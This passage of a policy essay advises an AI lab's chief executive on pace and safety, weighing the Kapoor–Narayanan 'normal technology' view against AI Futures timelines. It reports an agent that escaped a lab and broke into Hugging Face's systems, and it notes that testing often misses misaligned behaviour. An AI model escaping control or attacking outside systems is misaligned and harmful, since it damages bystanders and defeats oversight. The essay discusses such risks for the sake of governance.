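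METR's estimate is compatible with the rejected papers, because METR measured how fast people and AI progress together, while Kapoor's group tested whether agents could do a whole research project alone. Even if agents cannot choose a good research question, they may still double the pace of researchers who can. The rejected papers also date from July 2026 at the latest, before GPT-6 Astra and the other autumn models, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

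The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for the view that institutions control the pace, because it harmed a company that had not adopted the product. Slow adoption protects a hospital from a bad diagnostic tool, but not from an agent that escapes a lab and breaks into the hospital's computers. Kapoor and his colleagues have an answer in their emphasis on resilience, since better-defended systems would resist the agent whoever built it. Even so, the incident gives the head of a lab a responsibility that makers of most ordinary software do not have.

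Forecasts of rapid change have moved a lot too. In November 2025, three members of the AI Futures group gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that could do virtually everything people can. The dates appeared in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor. A superhuman AI researcher is a narrower milestone, but the group's timelines still shortened sharply within a year. A chief executive should not stake a lab on either side's dates.

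The two sides agreed in that statement that testing often fails to detect misaligned behaviour, that independent auditors should examine models during and after training, and that AI should not control critical systems, including technology companies. The head of a lab could act on these points without deciding who is right about superintelligence.

The choice matters more for pace. If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, a lab that delays a useful model gives up real benefits for little extra safety. But if Lifland and his colleagues are right, the next year may be the last in which a delay would help. Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself without human help. ARI would require each lab to report its progress towards that point to the government every quarter, and any major change within four business days. A chief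 executive who tells the public that this point is close could start publishing the same information now.
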